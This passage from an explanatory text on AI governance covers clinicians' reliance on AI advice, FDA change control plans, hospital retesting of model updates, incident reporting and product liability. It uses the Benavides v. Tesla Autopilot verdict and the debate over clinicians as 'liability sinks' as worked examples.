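Results vary with the staff and the task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, found that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they said they trusted these less than the correct ones. Asking staff how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it. The paper contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues,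 in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The explanations discussed earlier do not reliably solve this problem.

Reliance can also grow with use. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each trust accept or reject the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, experienced radiographers worked in sessions set aside for the task, and their agreement with the products stayed at about 72 percent. At the other, trainee radiologists fitted the work around clinical duties and on-call shifts. Their agreement rose from about 71 percent in the first session to 83 percent in the tenth, according to the study's fitted model, though no single reader's trend was strong enough to rule out chance. The trainees may have become complacent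 or learned when the products were right. The researchers could not tell which because they had no confirmed diagnoses.

### When a supervisor is a real control

A safety case can count a supervisor as a control if the user organisation has measured how many errors its staff catch under normal working conditions, and if staff catch them early enough to prevent harm. Drills can provide the first measurement. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong advice, and a hospital can record the results. By the formula for trials without a failure, staff would have to catch all 29 of 29 wrong recommendations to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 90 percent. Staff who know they are in a drill will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night, so the result may overstate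 how many errors they normally catch.

If staff miss too many errors, the hospital can ask clinicians to record their own assessment before they see the model's. This protects their judgment but takes time. The hospital can also give each supervisor fewer cases, or the developer can add an automatic safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

Some organisations will do none of this and only name a person who must approve each output. That person can catch an occasional gross error, but if they have 20 seconds per case, no independent information and a manager who complains about delays, the approval step mainly changes who gets blamed. The safety case should not count this step as reducing risk until someone has measured its effect.

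### Changes agreed in advance

When monitoring reveals a decline, the usual remedy is an update, which can introduce new errors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes that need review. This discourages manufacturers from retraining their models. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review planned changes together with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version keeps:

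- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it may happen, whether software makes it automatically, and whether it applies everywhere or only at certain sites.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against limits fixed in advance, release the update and inform users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

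One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for unstable patients in intensive care. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. If the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins, it needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan did not cover that use. The manufacturer must not release an update that fails its tests unless it can resolve the failure.

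The manufacturer should compare each update with both the previous version and the original. If it compared each update only with the previous version, five updates that each lowered the alarm's sensitivity by 2 percentage points could all pass, reducing it from 80 to 70 percent.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data had not been used in training, and do no worse than the old version in each subgroup.

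Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had one. The study could not identify the barriers to using them. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresees, a limitation that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticises in similar plans proposed for EU device law. The AI Act already exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider defined them in the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

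### What the user organisation has to retest

The manufacturer's tests show that an update works on the manufacturer's data. Before a hospital can check the update on its own patients, it has to know that the update has happened. Among the American plans that described how users would be told, 70 percent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33 percent on a message on the device's screen and 30 percent on direct contact with customers (some used several methods). Ward staff are unlikely to reread the instructions unprompted, so they may miss an update announced only there.

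Before a new version goes live, the hospital should:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same few hundred stored cases, and have a clinician review those where they disagree.
2. Count the alarms at the current threshold. A new version may rank patients equally well but give them all higher scores, which would flood the ward with alarms.
3. Compare the results for important local groups.
4. Check that every input still arrives correctly and that the display still shows what staff expect.
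5. Keep the old version available, with a written rule for when to go back to it.

The monitoring count restarts from zero after each update. A hospital with ten cases a month and two updates a year will never collect 109 cases on one version, so it depends on the stored cases and pooled data. The developer can help by spacing out its updates and stating which earlier results still apply.

Hospitals also make changes themselves. If a hospital moves the alarm threshold within the range that the developer tested, it should repeat the second and third steps and record who approved the change. Outside that range, the developer's evidence no longer applies and the hospital has to produce its own. If it retrains the model, it may also become the provider under the AI Act. An FDA change plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, not the hospital's. A new scanner or a cut in night staffing can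 matter as much as a new threshold, even though the model itself has not changed, so the person responsible for the model needs to hear about such changes before they happen.

### Reporting incidents

When a patient or worker is harmed, the user organisation usually learns of it first, and the developer can find the cause only if someone reports it. The table gives the main reporting deadlines in US medical device rules (Part 803 of the federal regulations) and in the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

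| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Hospital, after a death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US medical devices | Hospital, after a serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | FDA | Usually 30 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately |
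| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, a duty that will matter once the high-risk rules apply. For medical devices, the Act leaves most reports of physical harm to device law. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, adds that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague. The European Commission has published draft guidance with examples. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction may include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy.

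These reporting rules are poorly suited to a slow decline in performance. In the sepsis example, the alarm missed 33 patients instead of 22, but nobody can tell which 11 it would have caught before, so each case looks like an ordinary miss. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. British rules go a little further. Since June 2025, according to *Information on how AI is used in Health*, manufacturers have had to report significant increases in incidents that would not individually need a report. This works only if hospitals pass on the minor incidents, so a contract should require them to report whenever a monitoring result crosses an agreed limit, even if nobody has been hurt.

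A useful report includes the model version, the settings, the input, the output, and what the operator saw and did. The developer can then work out which part of the safety case was wrong.

| What the yard reports | What the developer has to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A collision in a month when 15 percent of obstacles came at night | Whether the yard could tell that it had passed the 9 percent limit |
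| Three misses in two weeks, with every condition met | The claimed failure rate and the data behind it |
| A truck that drove into a hanging crane hook | The list of hazards, which covered only objects on the ground |
| An operator who took 25 seconds to answer | The assumption that one person can watch three trucks |

Under the detector's conditions of use, the yard should stop using it after any of the first three. Other yards also need to know, because a detector that misses a crane hook in one yard will probably miss one in another. British medical device manufacturers already have to send safety notices to affected customers when they correct a fault in products on the market.

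## Deciding who answers for harm

A developer reads an incident report to find the mistake in its safety case, but after a serious injury, a judge, an insurer or a hospital's lawyer also reads it to decide who has to pay. They reconstruct what happened, look for a duty that somebody failed to meet, and apply liability law, which can make a developer pay even if it met every duty.

### From the injury to a missed duty

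Suppose a truck in the invented freight yard hits a worker at two in the morning. The investigator needs the camera images, the software version, the light-meter readings and a record of the operator's screen, all from the minute before the impact. These records may show that the detector missed the worker, that the brakes failed, or that the truck sent a request for help while the operator was busy with a fourth truck. The investigator then compares these facts with the safety case, the conditions of use and the yard's own procedures to see who should have prevented the failure.

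Kroll and colleagues warn against looking for a single root cause, because accidents usually have several contributing causes. An investigator who finds that the operator answered late should also ask who assigned that operator four trucks when the limit was three.

A missed duty leads to liability only if it caused the harm, which can be hard to show for a statistical condition. Suppose 15 percent of the yard's obstacles came at night, when the limit was 9 percent. If the detector was no worse at spotting any particular obstacle and the total number of obstacles stayed the same, 9 of every 15 night obstacles would have come at night anyway. The chance that a given night accident resulted from the excess is therefore 6 in 15, or 40 percent. Civil courts generally ask whether a breach more likely than not caused the harm, so this breach alone might not be enough. If 40 percent of the obstacles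 came at night, the chance would be 31 in 40. Causation is easier to show for a condition that applies at a particular moment. If the lamps were out and the detector works well in good light, the breach directly explains the miss.

Slow declines raise the same problem. The sepsis alarm whose sensitivity fell from 80 to 70 percent missed 33 patients instead of 22. For each of the 33, the chance that the original alarm would have sounded is only one in three. Perhaps none of them could prove that the decline caused the miss, although it did for about 11.

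### Fault-based and strict liability

Under *fault-based liability*, mainly the law of negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict product liability*, the injured person must show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. Both also require proof of the harm and its cause.

| | Fault-based liability | Strict product liability |
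|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable for carelessness, such as skipping an obvious subgroup test | Liable if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| User organisation | Liable for its own carelessness and usually for its employees' | Usually not liable, unless it made or substantially changed the product |
| Operator | Liable for carelessness, though the employer often pays | Usually not liable |

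The difference matters for learned models because a developer can take every reasonable step and still release a model with a dangerous weakness. If nobody was careless, fault-based liability leaves the injured person without compensation. Strict liability puts the cost on the developer, which can insure against it and include it in the price.

Strict liability does not make the developer pay for every error. If a developer truthfully states that its sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 80 percent, one missed patient does not prove a defect. A court must decide how much safety people could expect, and the developer's published figures, instructions and advertising influence that decision.

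### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so courts will use both for years.

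The directive counts software as a product. Its recitals, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, include software that customers use over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to data or to property that is not used exclusively for work. The yard therefore could not claim for its truck, though the injured worker could claim for the injury.

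A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products connected to it. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so, which could matter for a sepsis alarm. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

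Updates extend the developer's responsibility past the date of sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided this was within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes this as a relaxation of the old rule, which was based strictly on the product as it was when first marketed. A developer that can update a hospital's model therefore takes a legal risk if it learns of dangerous drift and does nothing.

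The manufacturer can still argue that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect, either at release or while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is objective, so a developer that never tested its detector on people in work clothes could hardly use this defence. Member states may also exclude the defence, in some cases only for certain products.

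If an integrator builds a defective component into its product, both the integrator and the component's manufacturer are liable. A user organisation is normally outside the directive, but anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a model could therefore take on strict liability, as well as the provider's duties under the AI Act. However, "putting into service" requires a commercial activity, so it is less clear whether this applies to a public hospital.

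The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect how a product works. If they show that their claim is plausible, they can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a neural network's test log. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way.

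The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

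None of this helps a patient who complains that the hospital used a sound product carelessly. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people bring fault-based claims against both developers and user organisations. Courts could have ordered either to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some circumstances could have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Claims against user organisations therefore depend on each country's rules about fault and evidence.

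### Benavides v. Tesla

A settlement in the Tempe case left the company's share of the liability undecided, but the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned Tesla a specific percentage.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

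McGee settled a separate claim, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs had claimed defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The verdict concerned the first two. The table draws on Tesla's motion against the verdict (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla (2026).

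| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Answer from Tesla's side |
|---|---|---|
| No geofencing | The car should have blocked Autopilot on this road | This was not industry custom in 2019 |
| Weak driver monitoring | A camera should have checked that McGee was watching the road, instead of the car only checking for hands on the wheel | This was not industry custom either |
| Limited emergency braking | The car should have braked for the Tahoe | No car in 2019 braked for objects outside its lane, and such a system might brake for nothing and cause a collision |
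| Poor warnings | Tesla did not warn drivers adequately | Tesla gave clear, repeated warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed |

Tesla also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. But an accident can have more than one legal cause. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) accepts that his distraction was a necessary cause but still regards the verdict as a major vindication of the plaintiffs' defect theory. The geofencing argument concerns the same weakness the NTSB had identified after the Williston crash.

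Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test brings strict liability close to negligence, because the jury must judge the manufacturer's design choices against what was possible at the time.

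The first test made Tesla's advertising relevant, so the judge admitted statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, to help the jury decide what an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla objected that McGee had never heard the statements and that many concerned future cars. Because such statements can be admitted, a developer can weaken a careful warning in the manual by making bolder claims elsewhere.

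On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The following sums come from the awards listed in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's 67 percent, which Tesla does not owe | $86.4 million |
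| Tesla's 33 percent | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.6 million |

Juries do not explain their percentages, so nobody can tell how much each alleged defect counted. The punitive damages required a separate finding, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that Tesla had either knowingly done wrong or been grossly negligent, meaning that it consciously disregarded people's safety. Most of the money therefore depends on Tesla's conduct, even though the underlying claims were for strict liability.

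Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In late August 2025, it asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued, among other things, that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the compensation counted is only Tesla's share, the limit is about $128 million and Tesla's total falls to about $170 million. If it is the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the award is unaffected. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million.

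In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because a company that offers one becomes liable for leaving out others. Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

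The case may be a poor guide to claims by operators, because Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Marquette University Law School points out that in most US states, a driver who was 67 percent responsible for his own injuries would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

The split would also work differently under the EU directive, which does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a defective product and a third party's carelessness together cause the injury. On the same findings, a manufacturer would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then recover the driver's share from him if national law allowed it. The victims would not bear the risk that the driver could not pay. The directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million.

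### Clinicians as liability sinks

McGee could have avoided the crash by watching the road, but a clinician who follows a model's wrong advice may have had no comparable way to avoid the error. Lawton and colleagues, in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), argue that the usual arrangement, in which a model recommends and a clinician approves, reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the model. The clinician remains legally accountable for the decision without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over it. Lawton and colleagues add that this may worsen the distress clinicians suffer when a patient is harmed.

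The argument builds on earlier work by Habli and colleagues, including Lawton. They start from the two usual conditions of moral responsibility, control and understanding. A clinician who makes the final decision meets both conditions for that decision, but cannot change how the model reached its recommendation or be sure that the recommendation reflects their clinical intentions. Heavy workloads and growing reliance on the model further weaken the clinician's control. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody, including the developer, fully meets both conditions, and that developers and safety engineers should share moral accountability for harm to patients.

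One possible remedy, favoured by Lawton and colleagues, is to change the clinician's role so that the technology supports a decision made by clinician and patient together, instead of producing an answer for the clinician to approve. A hospital can also promise to cover its staff's legal costs and damages when they use an approved model as instructed, and can ask the developer for a similar promise in the purchase contract. Legislators can make the developer strictly liable, as the EU has done, so that the patient can claim from it without proving that anyone was careless. The developer may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital or clinician under national law, so the purchase contract should also settle who bears this cost.

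There is a good case for keeping some responsibility with the professional. Clinicians have information that the model lacks, and may recognise, for example, that an extremely abnormal blood result probably comes from a badly taken sample. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that accountability also guards against complacency and supports patients' trust. If clinicians could never be liable for following a model, they would have less reason to check it, and rejecting its advice might seem to be the only choice that carried legal risk.

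Negligence law may also protect clinicians better than the term "liability sink" suggests, because courts generally compare a clinician with competent colleagues. A clinician could cite the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists, to argue that a similar mistake was not negligent. If that argument succeeds and no product claim is available, the patient may get no compensation. A fairer division would make the developer or hospital pay for errors that competent staff usually miss, and leave clinicians liable for those they should have caught.

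### Who holds the evidence

The party that has to explain a decision often lacks the records to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings or later processing. Piernot's examples concern hiring and credit, but a hospital that bought a system to list patients' allergies would have the same difficulty. It could show that the list omitted penicillin, but not whether the model overlooked the note recording the allergy or never received it.

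In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, according to Michigan Public (2025). Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) calls this a cover-up. But in its motion, Tesla cites a ruling in which the court rejected the accusation that the company had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and found that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. The jury still heard about the dispute, and Tesla quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts as believing that it was the reason for the punitive damages. A company can therefore owe large damages for failing to find its own logs, even if it acted in good faith.

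The EU directive's disclosure rules reduce this imbalance but apply only between claimant and defendant. If a patient sues only the developer, the hospital is a third party, and whether the hospital must hand over its logs depends on national law. Disclosure also cannot produce records that nobody kept. The table lists the records each party should keep.

| Party | Records | What they can settle |
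|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every released version in working order, with its release date and settings | Whether the model gives the same output again |
| Developer | Data records, test results by subgroup, each edition of the safety case | Whether anyone could have discovered the defect before release |
| Developer | Incident reports, and decisions to issue or withhold an update | When the developer learned of the problem |
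| Integrator | Component versions, instructions to the model, retrieved documents, later processing | Which part of the system introduced the error |
| User organisation | Inputs and outputs, thresholds, staffing, training, local test and monitoring results | Whether it met the conditions of use |
| Operator | What the screen showed, what they decided and why | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

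How long to keep records depends on the time limits for claims. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is far too short. Storing every camera image for ten years would be expensive and could breach privacy rules, but a yard could keep a short record of each alert (time, version, settings and output) and preserve everything from the minutes around an accident. The purchase contract should require the developer to keep old versions and let the user organisation have an independent expert rerun them.

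### The safety case as evidence

A safety case can help the developer most in a negligence claim, because it records, before any accident, which hazards the developer considered, what it did about them and why it accepted the remaining risk. It can also show that the user organisation received a clear condition of use and broke it. Under strict liability, taking care is not a defence, but test results can still help show that the product met safety requirements or that nobody could have discovered the defect.

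The safety case can also help the claimant. Habli and colleagues quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, on how writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and decisions to accept risk, which a claimant's lawyer will look for. If SMIRK were a real car, a lawyer would soon find that its written requirement and its test report set different limits for repeated misses. A hazard that the developer listed but did not control shows that the developer knew of the danger. In *Benavides*, the judge similarly let the jury hear about earlier Autopilot accidents to show what Tesla knew.

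Developers may therefore be tempted to write less down, as the reluctance of SMIRK's partners to put their names to their work suggests, but a developer without records cannot show that it took care. Under the EU directive, if a developer withholds relevant evidence it has been ordered to disclose, its product is presumed defective. Leaving a hazard out of the safety case also gives little protection if an expert can show that a competent team would have found it. It is safer to record the hazard, the decision about it, the evidence available at the time and the name of the person who approved the decision. If monitoring later contradicts that decision, the developer needs to revise it promptly, because an outdated safety case alongside incident reports is strong evidence against the developer.
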